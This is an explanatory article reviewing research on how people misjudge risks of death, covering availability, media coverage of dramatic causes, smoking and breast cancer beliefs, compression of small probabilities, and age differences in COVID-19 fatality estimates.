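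In *Judgments of Risk Frequencies* (2005), Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser tested the idea of availability more directly, with students in Berlin. They compared four ways in which people might decide which of two causes kills more:

- They recall deaths among their family, friends and acquaintances, and choose the cause with more examples.
- They choose the cause whose name seems more familiar, which the researchers measured by counting mentions in German newspapers.
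- They have a roughly correct sense of how common each cause is, but their estimates move toward the average.
- They know only the typical toll for a category, such as diseases, accidents or natural hazards.

The researchers turned each of these into a numerical prediction. For recall, they asked 40 other people to write down how many deaths from each cause they could remember in their own circle. If these people remembered a total of 30 deaths from heart attacks and 10 from breast cancer, the researchers would predict that 30/(30 + 10), or 75 percent, of respondents would choose heart attacks. They also moved these counts slightly toward their average to allow for random error. Forty-five students then judged the original 106 pairs using German death rates. Others judged which of two cancers or two infections had more new cases each year.

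Students' recall of cases among people they knew and their general sense of frequency predicted their choices about equally well. Across the first two studies, predictions from each missed the actual percentages by about 20 points, compared with 27 for predictions from newspaper mentions and 29 for those from categories. In analyses of individual students, recall usually did better for cancers and the general sense of frequency for infections. Most students could not remember anyone with the rarer diseases, so recall gave a prediction for only 24 percent of the pairs of cancers and infections. The researchers concluded that people probably switch between methods depending on what they know.

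If people do rely on their own circle, they are using a fairly good guide. The number of deaths people recalled correlated at 0.87 with the true tolls, compared with 0.43 for the number of newspaper mentions.

The German students also estimated yearly deaths, after learning that about 850,000 people died in Germany each year. As in Oregon, their estimates differed too little between rare and common causes, and they made some of the same errors about particular causes. Accidents and diabetes each killed about 21,000 Germans a year, but the median estimate was 80,000 for accidents and 400 for diabetes.

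Hertwig and colleagues doubted, however, that the flattening shows a bias. Random errors can produce the same shape, because the lowest tolls leave more room to overestimate than to underestimate, and the highest tolls do the reverse. When the researchers instead started from the estimates and looked up the average true toll behind each one, the pattern reversed: people seemed to underestimate rare causes and overestimate common ones. They calculated that random error explains much, but not all, of the inaccuracy. They also found that estimates were typically off by a factor of about three, roughly the same as when people estimate the populations of countries, so death tolls may be no harder to judge than other large quantities that people seldom look up.

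### Do people overestimate dramatic causes?

The best-known conclusion from the Oregon experiments is that people overestimate dramatic causes of death, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate less dramatic ones, such as diabetes, because the news overreports the former and underreports the latter. Pachur (2024) points out in *The perception of dramatic risks* that the original researchers never tested this statistically. They looked at which causes lay furthest from the curve and noticed that the ones above it seemed sensational.

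Pachur searched for later studies that had repeated the experiment with at least half of the original causes. Only two, the Berlin study and a Swiss study with 85 participants, had measured both people's estimates and media coverage. Pachur classified 22 of the 41 causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic, and ranked all the causes by actual deaths, estimated deaths and media coverage. Pachur then tested whether dramatic causes ranked higher by estimated deaths, or by media coverage, than by actual deaths.

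In the media, dramatic causes clearly moved up the list relative to undramatic ones, by about a quarter of its length across the three data sets, or roughly ten places out of 41. In people's estimates, they moved up about one place.

Pachur measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are if dramatic causes differ from undramatic ones with how likely they are if there is no difference. The Oregon estimates were 8.2 times as likely if there was a difference. The German and Swiss estimates were each between four and five times as likely if there was no difference (a Bayes factor of about 0.22). The three data sets together were about seven times as likely if there was no difference.

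The gap between accidents and diabetes in the German figures is very large, but the students underestimated two other dramatic causes of death, drowning and fire. They estimated 51 deaths a year from drowning, when the true figure was 538, and 200 from fire, when it was 526.

The evidence is less clear across all eleven of Pachur's data sets, which include studies that measured only people's estimates. Dramatic causes gained about two places out of 41 in the estimates, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to about four places. The Bayes factor was 0.40, too close to 1 to show clearly whether there was an effect. Pachur also had 250 people rate how dramatic each cause was from 1 to 9. When these ratings replaced the two categories, the plausible range for the effect was entirely above zero, although the Bayes factor of 0.67 still slightly favored no effect.

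Ranks are a conservative measure, as Pachur accepts, because they ignore the size of an error. In the Oregon group that knew how many people died in road accidents, accidents as a whole already had the highest estimate, at 86,537, and an estimate of a million would have ranked no higher. The sorting of causes should have made it easier to find an effect in the Oregon data, because it relied partly on the original researchers' remarks about which overestimated causes were sensational. The moderate evidence there may therefore be slightly overstated, though the independent ratings gave a similar result for those data.

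It is well established that the media favor dramatic deaths, but in most of the later data this has little or no effect on people's estimates. Pachur found that the deaths people remembered in their own circles predicted their estimates in all three main data sets, while media coverage predicted them only in Oregon. People still misjudge particular causes. Students in Oregon and Berlin both vastly underestimated diabetes, and its lack of drama is only one possible reason.

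### Women's estimates of their own risk of breast cancer

Most of these experiments asked about deaths in a whole country. People's estimates of their own risk can be wrong in the opposite direction. In the 1990s, American researchers mailed a questionnaire to 200 women aged 40 to 50 who were in the records of the Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center and had never had breast cancer. The 145 who replied described their risk factors, then estimated their chance of developing breast cancer and of dying of it within ten years, with and without screening.

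The researchers compared the answers with probabilities calculated from each woman's risk factors, national figures for her age and the results of screening trials. The median woman overestimated her chance of dying of breast cancer by a factor of 22, and the middle half of the women overestimated theirs by factors of 11 to 74.

The women also overestimated the benefit of screening. Their median estimate was that it would prevent 6 deaths per 100 women over ten years, while the calculated benefit was 0.04 per 100. That calculation assumed that screening reduces deaths by 10 percent, so the risk without screening would be about 0.4 deaths per 100 women (0.04/0.10). The median ratio of perceived to calculated risk was 22, which suggests that a typical woman put her own risk at about 9 percent.

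Rounding up to the nearest whole percentage cannot explain an error of this size. A woman who knew that her risk was 0.4 percent and wrote 1 percent would overestimate it by a factor of 2.5, and three quarters of the women overestimated theirs by a factor of at least 11. The researchers had also taken known risk factors into account, so women's private knowledge about their own risk is a weaker explanation here than in most surveys. But the sample was small and came from one medical centre's records, so the exact factor may not hold for American women in general.

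### Smoking and lung cancer

Economists and psychologists have argued for decades about whether smokers understand their risk of lung cancer. *Do Smokers Underestimate Risks?* (Viscusi, 1990) used a national survey of 3,119 Americans and found that both smokers and nonsmokers greatly overestimated the lung cancer risk from cigarettes. People who believed the risk was higher were less likely to smoke. *Smoking Risks in Spain*, by Antoñanzas, Viscusi and colleagues, later found similar beliefs about lung cancer among Spaniards.

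Slovic (2000), in *Rejoinder*, called Viscusi's methods deeply flawed, partly because they neglected optimism. A smoker can believe that cigarettes kill a large share of smokers and still expect not to be one of them. Another survey tested this by asking one sample of smokers about their own risk and a separate sample about the average smoker's. Smokers asked about themselves gave a lower risk of lung cancer than those asked about the average smoker. Their estimates also hardly rose with the number of cigarettes they smoked a day, so they were poor at distinguishing higher from lower risk, regardless of how high or low their estimates were overall.

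The smokers in that survey also put their risk of getting any cancer slightly below their risk of getting lung cancer, even though the first risk includes the second. Since people's answers can be this inconsistent, it seems unwise to treat them as precise beliefs about probability.

How accurate people's estimates seem also depends on how researchers compare smokers with nonsmokers. According to a summary of later research by the AAU, an association of American universities, most Americans overestimate the difference between the two groups' lung cancer rates but underestimate the ratio. Someone would make both errors by guessing, for example, that a 60-year-old White American man has a 10 percent chance of dying of lung cancer within ten years if he has never smoked and a 30 percent chance if he smokes. The benchmarks below are the National Cancer Institute figures cited earlier.

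| | Never smoked | Current smoker | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 3 |
| Benchmark | 0.3% | 3.8% | 3.5 points | about 13 |

This person overestimates the smoker's risk by a factor of eight, and the difference between a smoker's and a nonsmoker's risk by a factor of almost six. But the person thinks smoking triples the risk, when it actually multiplies it by about 13. An economist who looked at the first two errors would say that the person overestimates the danger of smoking, while a psychologist who looked at the last would say that the person underestimates it.

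The researchers in the AAU summary looked at decisions to start and stop smoking to find out which comparison matters for behaviour. People who perceived a higher ratio were less likely to start and more likely to quit. This suggests that the ratio is the better measure of what people understand about smoking, though people may also change their beliefs after they quit.

### Cancer and heart disease in a recent British survey

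In an online survey in May 2022, Brown, Sillence and Pepper asked 1,463 British adults how likely they were to die of each of 20 causes before the age of 81 (*Perceptions of control over different causes of death and the accuracy of risk estimations*, 2023). They answered on a slider from 0 ("very unlikely") to 100 ("very likely"). The average answer was 51 for cancer and 48 for cardiovascular disease, which affects the heart and blood vessels.

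These numbers can't be read as percentages, because together they would leave a chance of only about 1 percent for every other cause of death and for living to 81. The same people gave themselves an average chance of 73 percent of reaching the average life expectancy for their sex if they looked after their health as well as they could. The ratings for individual cancers are also too high to be percentages that fit the rating for cancer in general. Women rated breast cancer at 42, and the whole sample rated bowel cancer at 36 and lung cancer at 30, which sum to 108, about twice the general rating.

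The ratings are better evidence of which causes people consider most likely, and respondents did well on this. They thought they were most likely to die from cancer, circulatory disease or respiratory disease, which are also the three largest categories of avoidable death in the United Kingdom.

They were less accurate about the country as a whole. Brown and colleagues asked them to divide 100 avoidable deaths among seven categories. On average they gave 22 to alcohol and drugs, about 10 too many, and 19 to cancer, about 16 too few. Someone who knew nothing and divided the deaths evenly would give about 14 to each category and make both errors too, so the format probably pulls some answers toward an even split. But an even split does not explain why respondents ranked alcohol and drugs first, when the category actually ranks fourth. For their own deaths, they ranked it last. People can therefore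 think a cause of death is common in the population but unlikely for themselves, much as smokers rate the average smoker's risk above their own.

### How large the errors are

In the table, the American estimates of yearly deaths come from the students whom Lichtenstein and colleagues told about road accidents, and the German estimates come from Hertwig and colleagues' students. The stated value and benchmark for a woman's own risk of breast cancer are the approximate figures calculated above.

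| Disease | Question | Stated value | Benchmark | Ratio error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measles | Deaths a year, United States | 331 | 5 | 66 |
| Breast cancer | Own chance of dying within ten years, American women aged 40 to 50 | about 9% | about 0.4% | 22 |
| Breast cancer | Deaths a year, United States | 3,607 | 31,160 | 0.12 |
| Breast cancer | Deaths a year, Germany | 4,000 | 18,249 | 0.22 |
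| Lung cancer | Deaths a year, United States | 9,723 | 75,850 | 0.13 |
| Lung cancer | Deaths a year, Germany | 8,000 | 37,728 | 0.21 |
| Diabetes | Deaths a year, United States | 2,138 | 38,950 | 0.05 |
| Diabetes | Deaths a year, Germany | 400 | 21,820 | 0.02 |
| Heart disease | Deaths a year, United States | 25,900 | 738,000 | 0.04 |
| Heart disease | Deaths a year, Germany | 50,000 | 410,869 | 0.12 |
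| All cancers | Share of avoidable deaths, United Kingdom | 19% | about 35% | 0.5 |

The size of the error depends mostly on what the question asks for. Breast cancer is both one of the largest overestimates and a large underestimate. The Oregon students' estimate of 3,607 deaths a year, spread over roughly 100 million American women, comes to a risk of about 0.035 percent over ten years. The women in the later study put their own risk more than 200 times higher. They were older than the students, and at an age when the disease is more common, but their calculated risk was still only about 0.4 percent. People tend to underestimate the larger death tolls on a list, which include breast cancer when the question is about the whole country, but they tend to overestimate risks that are a fraction of 1 percent, such as one woman's risk from the disease over the next ten years.

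The estimates also depend on the disease and on any figure given in the instructions. Diabetes killed more people than breast cancer in both countries, but both groups of students thought it killed fewer. The Oregon students given the number of deaths from electrocution estimated that measles killed 85 people a year, about a quarter of the estimate from those given the number for road accidents.

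The choice of average can also change the result. The table's values for yearly deaths are geometric means or medians. Ordinary means would be higher, which would make the overestimate for measles larger and the underestimates for diabetes and heart disease smaller.

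## Why small probabilities are reported too high

People overestimate small proportions on subjects as different as breast cancer and red hair, so the error probably comes partly from how they produce a percentage, regardless of what they know about the disease. Some mechanisms require only a few careless respondents, while others depend on how people handle numbers they are unsure of.

### Errors near zero

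People can overstate a tiny risk by much more than they can understate it, so their errors don't cancel out in the mean. If 95 percent of respondents give exactly the right answer and the other 5 percent say "50" whatever the question, the mean estimate of a small risk will still be too high.

| True probability | Mean answer | Ratio error | Point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.5% | 250 | +2.5 |
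| 1% | 3.45% | 3.45 | +2.45 |
| 5% | 7.25% | 1.45 | +2.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 92.75% | 0.98 | −2.25 |

If 95 percent of respondents give their exact risk and the other 5 percent answer "50 percent", a true risk of 0.01 percent produces a mean answer of 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 50, or about 2.5 percent, which is 250 times too high. For a true risk of 5 percent, the mean is only 45 percent too high. A group with a tiny risk can therefore look badly misinformed even when 19 in 20 of its members know the exact figure. At a true risk of 0.01 percent, fewer than 2 answers of "50 percent" in 1,000 would make the mean ten times too high. At 5 percent, everyone would have to answer "50 percent" to produce an error that large.

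Errors raise the mean estimate even when overestimates and underestimates are equally common and off by the same factor. If half of a group underestimates a 0.01 percent risk by a factor of ten and the other half overestimates it by a factor of ten, their answers are 0.001 and 0.1 percent. The mean is about 0.05 percent, five times the true risk.

The problem also affects questions about people's own lives, which they can presumably answer. StatsChat (2025), a New Zealand statistics blog, gives the example of virgin births in a longitudinal survey of young people. When almost nobody has had an experience, a few people who tick the wrong box can outnumber those who have really had it.

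In January 2022, the polling company YouGov asked Americans to estimate the size of 45 groups. The mean estimate for transgender adults was 21 percent, when the true share is about 1 percent. To test how far simple error could explain this result, the psychologist Danielle Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, simulated a population in which half the people know every answer exactly and the other half pick a number between 0 and 100 at random. In that population, the expected mean for a 1 percent group is 25.5 percent, not far from the 21 percent in the survey.

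As Navarro says, the simulation cannot fully explain the high estimates, and the median helps to show why. To match the survey's mean of 21 percent, about 41 percent of people would have to guess at random. The other 59 percent would answer 1 percent, so the median would also be 1 percent, well below the survey's 12 percent. If 57 percent guessed, the median would rise to 12 percent, but the mean would be about 29 percent. Many people who weren't guessing must also have given figures that were too high.

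The same check applies to COVID-19, where young Americans' median estimate was 2 percent, about 200 times the benchmark. A minority of very high answers could explain their mean of 8 percent, but a few careless respondents could not raise the median that far.

### Answers of 50 and 0

By the late 1990s, several surveys had asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking, and far more people answered 50 than seemed appropriate. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found in two studies that this "blip" at 50 disappeared when respondents saw a scale with explicit options instead of supplying their own number. They concluded that some people write 50 because they are thinking of "fifty-fifty", which they use to mean that they have no idea.

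*Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2000) describes some answers of "50 percent" as standing for the phrase "fifty-fifty" rather than for a probability of 50 percent. An experiment with 1,202 people in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) supports this connection with words. Participants saw probabilities in words, in numbers or in both, and the excess of 50 percent answers was a bigger problem when they saw only words.

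To find people who say 50 only because they are unsure of the chance, a survey can ask everyone who gives that answer whether they mean the event is as likely to happen as not or just don't know. A researcher who deleted every 50 would lose some of the most important answers, because someone with a serious illness may really mean 50 percent.

Without a follow-up question, researchers can only estimate how many of the 50s are excessive. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) examined how to redistribute them in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*. To take a simple version of the idea, suppose 110 of 1,000 respondents say 50, while about 10 say 45 and 10 say 55. Judging by the neighbouring answers, about 100 of the 50s are excessive. If the other 900 answers have a mean of 3 percent, the mean for everyone is 7.7 percent. Redistributing the 100 excess answers in the same proportions as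 the other 900 answers brings the mean back to 3 percent.

This correction assumes that people who say "fifty-fifty" would otherwise have answered like everyone else. But people who have no idea of the risk could well have given higher figures than people who had thought about it, or no figure at all. The correction also doesn't account for vague answers below 50 percent. Navarro suggests that people who say 20 percent often mean that they don't know but think the figure is small. For a risk of 0.01 percent, an answer of 20 distorts the results nearly as much as an answer of 50, and it doesn't stand out in the data.

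Some respondents err in the other direction by answering exactly zero. Hardly anyone's risk of dying from an infection is zero, but a respondent may round a tiny risk down or may not want to think about it. When the true risk is very small, these zeros do little to offset the high answers in the average. It takes about 5,000 zeros to cancel a single answer of 50 percent if the true risk is 0.01 percent, compared with nine if the true risk is 5 percent.

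Zeros have a much larger effect on other measures. If more than half of a group answers zero, the median is zero, and the group seems to think there is no risk. Researchers also can't take the logarithm of zero. For this reason, Enke and Graeber (2023) replaced answers of 0 percent with 1 percent in one analysis in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, which made almost no difference to their results. But in a study of young adults' risk of dying from COVID-19, the same replacement would turn a slight underestimate into an overestimate by a factor of 100.

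### Compression toward the middle

Compression goes further than focal answers, because it can affect everyone's estimate at once. In its linear form, a person's answer is a weighted average of the true probability and a middle value, often 50 percent:

stated = (1 − w) × true + w × 0.5.

The weight w is 0 for a perfectly accurate person and 1 for someone who always says 50 percent. With w = 0.3, a person whose true chance is 5 percent would report 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 50 = 18.5 percent.

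The YouGov estimates follow this pattern fairly well. The straight line that Navarro fitted to them is roughly 29 percent plus 0.43 times the true share, which corresponds to a weight of 0.57 on a middle value of 51 percent. But the line cannot hold for very small shares, because it implies that people would put the size of a nonexistent group at 29 percent. Navarro points out that if a survey asked what share of people are taller than six metres, everyone would correctly say zero. The data already show some departure from the line, since the mean estimate was below it for all five groups with a true share of 0 or 1 percent.

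The log-odds form allows for this bending. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. In this form, people average the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities:

log odds(stated) = γ × log odds(true) + (1 − γ) × log odds(middle).

A γ of 1 means no compression. If the middle is 50 percent, its odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the last term disappears. With γ = 0.5, the stated odds are then the square root of the true odds. A true risk of 0.01 percent has odds of 1 to 9,999. The square root of 9,999 is about 100, so the person states odds of about 1 to 100, or 0.99 percent.

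The two forms are almost indistinguishable over much of the scale and completely different near zero:

| True probability | Linear, w = 0.3 | Log-odds, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 15.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 15.0% | 0.99% |
| 1% | 15.7% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 18.5% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 81.3% |

Under linear compression, the answer never falls below 15 percent, however small the risk. Results from a study that tested only probabilities between 5 and 95 percent would barely distinguish the two forms, and would not reliably predict what people say about a risk of 1 in 10,000. Under both forms, higher risks get higher answers, so neither form alone can make people at higher risk give lower answers.

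The middle value matters as much as the amount of compression. If it is 10 percent instead of 50, the log-odds form with γ = 0.5 turns a true 0.01 percent into 0.33 percent, a third of the previous figure. The middle value also seems to depend on the question. The flat curve through the Oregon students' estimates of yearly deaths corresponds to a γ of about 0.4, but in the group that knew the toll of road accidents, the estimates changed from too high to too low at roughly 0.0004 percent of the American population, far below 50 percent. People therefore overestimate only the probabilities that are small for the scale on which they are answering, and on a percentage scale that includes nearly every risk of death.

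#### Uncertainty about the answer

Enke and Graeber tested whether people compress more when they are unsure of the right answer. They call this doubt cognitive uncertainty and measured it in online experiments with more than 3,000 people.

In one task, a computer secretly chose one of two bags of red and blue balls, drew one or more balls from it and showed them to the participant. Participants knew how likely the computer was to choose each bag and what each bag contained. They estimated the chance that it had chosen bag A, which can be calculated exactly. They then said how certain they were that the best possible answer was within one percentage point of their own. Someone who was 70 percent certain had a cognitive uncertainty of 30 percent.

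Participants expressed some uncertainty about 93 percent of these answers. When the correct probability rose by 10 points, the average answer rose by about 7 points among people who expressed no uncertainty and by about 5 points among people who expressed an uncertainty of 50 percent. Enke and Graeber found the same pattern when people forecast the stock market. That task is closer to a disease survey, because in both cases respondents aren't given the information they need.

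Uncertain people might differ from confident people in other ways, so the researchers also made the problems harder for randomly chosen participants. They replaced simple percentages with expressions such as (7 × 6 / 2 − 11) percent, which equals 10 percent. These participants' uncertainty about the bags was almost half again as high, and their answers were closer to the middle, which is good evidence that difficulty causes compression.

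It is less clear how well the finding applies to tiny risks of death. Based on past returns, the stock market probabilities ranged from 1 to 99 percent. In the task with the bags, people were less uncertain when the correct answer was close to 0 or 100 percent. People who recognise that a disease is extremely unlikely to kill them may therefore compress their answers less than the experiments suggest. However, Enke and Graeber's attention and comprehension checks excluded more than half of the people who tried to take part, so the general public may find such questions harder than the participants did.

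#### Estimates of population shares

Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, tested the log-odds form on two surveys. In one, 11,527 people in 14 countries estimated the share of their country's population that was Muslim, unemployed, over 65 and so on. In the other, 38,339 people in 20 European countries estimated the share born abroad. The average estimates were too high for small groups and too low for large ones in 95 of 98 cases in the first survey and 19 of 20 in the second.

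The researchers then calculated what people would say if they knew every true share but compressed it in the same way. In the first survey, the average estimates typically differed from the true shares by 17 percentage points, but from these predictions by only 6. In the second survey, the differences were 9 and 5 points.

The results change how some well-known errors should be interpreted. People in all 14 countries overestimated the share of immigrants, in some cases by a factor of eight. But in most of these countries, the estimates were lower than the model predicted for groups of that size, so any effect specific to immigration seems to have lowered them slightly. Americans in the YouGov survey also overestimated the share of adults who are left-handed, putting it at 34 percent when the real share is 10 to 12 percent, and few people would attribute this to fear of left-handed people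 or to the news.

Landy and colleagues argue that compression can be sensible. Someone who has met almost no Cambodian Americans might reasonably suspect that their experience is unrepresentative and move their estimate toward the size of a more typical group. This reduces the average error over many questions, though it makes estimates for the smallest groups too high. A person who has heard of no young adults dying from a new infection could reason the same way.

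The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the amount of compression and the middle value to suit the same estimates they used to judge the model. A flexible curve will always reduce the error somewhat. For the first survey, they also had only national averages, and a smooth curve through averages doesn't show that any individual answers this way. *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the argument for compression, and researchers have challenged its account experimentally.

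### A personal tendency to give high numbers

Bordalo and colleagues' practice question about red hair can be used to measure how readily people give high numbers. Fear and political opinions should have little effect on the answers, so a high guess is weak evidence of a person's attitude to the pandemic.

Bordalo and colleagues divided their respondents into thirds by their guess of how many Americans have red hair. People in the top third said more than 50 in 1,000, over three times the true figure. They put the COVID-19 fatality rate for the general population at 12.2 percent on average, compared with 7.0 percent in the bottom third. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, health, education and other characteristics. The red-hair guess was a better predictor of someone's fatality estimate than the number of COVID-19 deaths in their state. An increase of one standard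 deviation in the guess went with an increase of 0.165 standard deviations in the fatality estimate, compared with 0.059 for state deaths.

This tendency helps explain why people's estimates differ, but it explains much less of the overall error. Even in the bottom third, the mean estimate was about ten times the benchmark of 0.68 percent.

Compression would produce some correlation of this kind, since a person who is unsure about numbers will overestimate both redheads and deaths. A habit of choosing large numbers would too. Bordalo and colleagues prefer the explanation that some people rely less on statistics and more on experiences that help them imagine an event. They point out that respondents with high red-hair guesses were generally more sensitive to their own experiences. Experiences associated with higher fatality estimates raised these respondents' answers more than other people's,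 and experiences associated with lower estimates reduced them more.

That greater sensitivity is evidence against random answering, because people who answer at random shouldn't be sensitive to anything. It is weaker evidence against a habit of using large numbers, because someone who doubles every figure also doubles the difference an illness makes to their answer, at least if the researcher measures everyone's answers on the same scale. The statistical evidence for the greater sensitivity is also modest, with p-values of 0.06 for the experiences measured in all three surveys and 0.03 for those measured only in the last two.

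### Mistaken beliefs and distorted answers

A respondent who overstates a risk may believe that it is large, or may have a reasonable sense of it and express it badly. *The psychophysics of society*, a follow-up to Landy and colleagues' work, argues that an estimate never reflects a belief directly, because people have to turn their impression into the format the question requires. People who only struggle with percentages may still behave sensibly, without the needless precautions that a mistaken belief may prompt.

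The blip at 50 is the clearest case of a distorted answer. It disappears when people see a scale with explicit options. Since the scale gives them no information about breast cancer, the original format must have caused the blip.

In Enke and Graeber's lottery experiments, participants read the exact chance of winning a prize and said how much money the lottery was worth to them, so they could not be mistaken about the probability. For chances below 50 percent, people with an uncertainty of 50 percent valued the lottery more highly than people with no uncertainty, by about 7.5 percent of the prize. For higher chances, they valued it less. Compression can therefore occur even when people know the probability. Because these participants were making decisions about money, compression may also affect what people do, not only how they answer surveys.

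Other experiments suggest that some errors arise before people give an answer. In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) challenge Guay and colleagues' account with studies in which participants saw sets of Black and White faces and estimated the share of each. When 45 percent of the faces were Black, the average estimate was significantly above 50 percent. Compression toward a middle value of 50 percent or less cannot push an estimate past 50. Kardosh and Sklar argue that minority faces attract more attention and are easier to remember, so people form a false impression of how many they saw. They accept that compression also contributes.

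When 25 percent of the faces in an experiment were Black, participants overestimated the share by more than when 25 percent were White. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, had disputed that social factors play a role, noting that people also overestimate the share of blue marbles in a mostly red set. The marble finding may be more relevant to disease. If rare things stand out whatever they are, deaths could stand out among a much larger number of recoveries, and people would sincerely overestimate the risk. However, none of these experiments involved disease.

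Bordalo and colleagues used people's guesses about red hair to predict their fatality estimates, and found that people with higher predicted estimates reported behaving more cautiously during the pandemic. This suggests that the high estimates are not purely a quirk of reporting, which should not make anyone more careful. But respondents described their own behaviour in the same survey, so people who tend to give high numbers may also have given high ratings of their own caution.

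Navarro describes studies in which researchers infer what people know from ordinary decisions, such as choosing the more common of two things, instead of asking for a number. In many of these studies, people seem to underestimate rare categories rather than overestimate them. Navarro warns that the tasks are too different for a direct comparison, so the results don't prove that people who overstate a risk in a survey actually know that it is lower.

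Researchers usually cannot tell whether a survey answer about dying from a disease matches what the person believes. A 25-year-old who says 2 percent may believe that 1 in 50 infected people like her will die, or she may believe that her death is very unlikely and use 2 percent to say so. Her answer adds the same number to the mean in both cases, and Landy and colleagues' model would fit both equally well. Asking her whether the infection is more likely to kill her than a year of driving would help, because she could answer without giving a percentage.

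## Estimates of dying from COVID-19, by age

If compression were the only error in people's estimates, older adults would still estimate a higher chance of dying from COVID-19 than young adults would. The two main American surveys of 2020 had opposite results on this. People's estimates of their own risk rose with age in the Understanding America Study but fell with age in the surveys by Bordalo and colleagues.

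### The two American surveys

Ciancio and colleagues analysed answers given in the Understanding America Study from 10 to 16 March 2020, when reported American deaths from COVID-19 rose from 28 to 85. Respondents' mean estimate of their chance of dying if infected was 13.8 percent, and the median was 3.8 percent. While 23.6 percent of people answered zero, another 23.6 percent answered 20 percent or more.

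The USC Schaeffer Center's summary of the survey, *Older Adults Perceived Higher Risk of Dying From COVID-19*, gives a mean estimate of 12 percent for people in their twenties and 24 percent for those aged 70 and over. Bruine de Bruin found that estimates still rose with age after adjusting for sex, race, education, income, employment and marital status.

Bordalo and colleagues surveyed 4,525 Americans in May, July, and November–December 2020. The youngest fifth of respondents, aged 18 to 30, estimated their chance of dying from COVID-19 at a mean of 8 percent and a median of 2 percent. The oldest fifth, aged 69 and over, gave a mean of 3.6 percent and a median of 1 percent.

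| | Understanding America Study | Opt-in survey by Bordalo's team |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2020 | March | May, July, November–December |
| Respondents | 6,666 | 4,525 |
| Recruitment | Randomly selected addresses | Paid volunteers |
| Whose risk | "You" | 1,000 people very similar to you |
| Form of answer | Percentage, marked on a line | Count out of 1,000 |
| Mean and median, all ages | 13.8% and 3.8% | 5.3% and 1% |
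| Mean, youngest group | 12% | 8% |
| Mean, oldest group | 24% | 3.6% |
| Oldest mean ÷ youngest mean | 2 | 0.45 |

Bordalo and colleagues used the Levin formula to calculate benchmarks of 0.01 percent for their youngest group and 4.7 percent for their oldest, a ratio of about 470 to 1. The larger 2022 analysis of fatality rates implies a ratio of about 165 to 1 between ages 75 and 25. By either measure, the actual risk differed far more between young and old than their answers did, even in the survey where the answers rose with age.

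The age groups in the two surveys are similar enough to judge them against the same benchmarks:

| Group | Mean answer | Benchmark | Ratio error | Point error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding America, twenties | 12% | 0.01% | 1,200 | +12 |
| Understanding America, 70 and over | 24% | 4.7% | 5 | +19 |
| Opt-in survey, 18 to 30 | 8% | 0.01% | 800 | +8 |
| Opt-in survey, 69 and over | 3.6% | 4.7% | 0.8 | −1 |

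Young adults were much less accurate than older adults in both surveys when error is measured as a ratio. But older adults in the Understanding America Study were further off in percentage points. Their average answer was 19 points too high, compared with 12 points for people in their twenties.

Linear compression can't explain these answers, because it always shrinks differences in percentage points. Between the youngest and oldest groups, the mean in the Understanding America Study rises by 12 points, while the benchmark rises by less than 5. Log-odds compression can produce this pattern. With γ at about 0.14 and a middle value of about 30 percent, it turns 0.01 percent into 12 percent and 4.7 percent into 24 percent. This is weak evidence for the log-odds form, since suitable values would fit almost any two averages that rise with age. But a γ of 0.14 means far stronger compression than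 the γ of about 0.4 in the Oregon students' estimates of yearly deaths.

The two surveys differ mainly in older people's estimates. Young people gave 12 percent in one and 8 percent in the other, which is fairly close for answers of this kind. The mean for older people was almost seven times as high in the Understanding America Study as in the opt-in survey. Explaining why young people exaggerate is therefore not enough to explain the opposite age gradients.

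### Whether older people underestimate their risk

The claim that older people underestimate their risk of dying from COVID-19 holds in the opt-in survey but not in the Understanding America Study.

In the opt-in survey, the median is better evidence than the mean that older people underestimated their risk. The mean for people aged 69 and over was only about a quarter below the benchmark, and the absence of nursing-home residents could explain a gap of that size. But at least half of the group gave 1 percent or less, which is less than half the 2.2 percent that the Levin formula gives for a 69-year-old, the youngest age in the group.

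In the Understanding America Study, the mean estimate among people aged 70 and over was about five times the benchmark. A minority of very high answers probably accounts for some of this gap. In the whole sample, the mean was 3.6 times the median. If the ratio was the same in this age group, their median estimate was about 7 percent, which is still above the benchmark.

How much young people overestimate their risk also depends on the benchmark. In their first results, reported in July 2020, Bordalo and colleagues put the fatality rate for ages 18 to 34 at about 0.2 percent at most, based on the estimates then available. Young people's median answer was 2 percent, so they concluded that the young overstated their risk more than tenfold. That answer is 200 times the later benchmark of 0.01 percent.

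### What people believed about other age groups

Besides asking about people like themselves, Bordalo and colleagues had respondents in the opt-in survey imagine 1,000 infected Americans in each of three age groups (under 40, 40 to 69, and 70 or over) and estimate how many in each group would die. Respondents of all ages gave higher median estimates for older groups, so they seem to have known that the risk rises with age. Thinking the disease was harmless to old people was not why older respondents gave low figures.

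However, young respondents expected more deaths in every group, including among people over 70. The table shows how the estimates in May 2020 changed with the respondent's age, holding income, education, health and other characteristics constant. The last column is the change per year of age multiplied by 50.

| People whose risk respondents judged | Change per extra year of respondent's age, deaths per 1,000 | Difference between a 75-year-old's and a 25-year-old's answer |
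|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | −1.30 | −65 |
| 40 to 69 | −1.97 | −99 |
| 70 and over | −2.20 | −110 |
| People like the respondent | −1.14 | −57 |

On average, 75-year-olds therefore estimated the death rate among people over 70 to be about 11 percentage points lower than 25-year-olds did.

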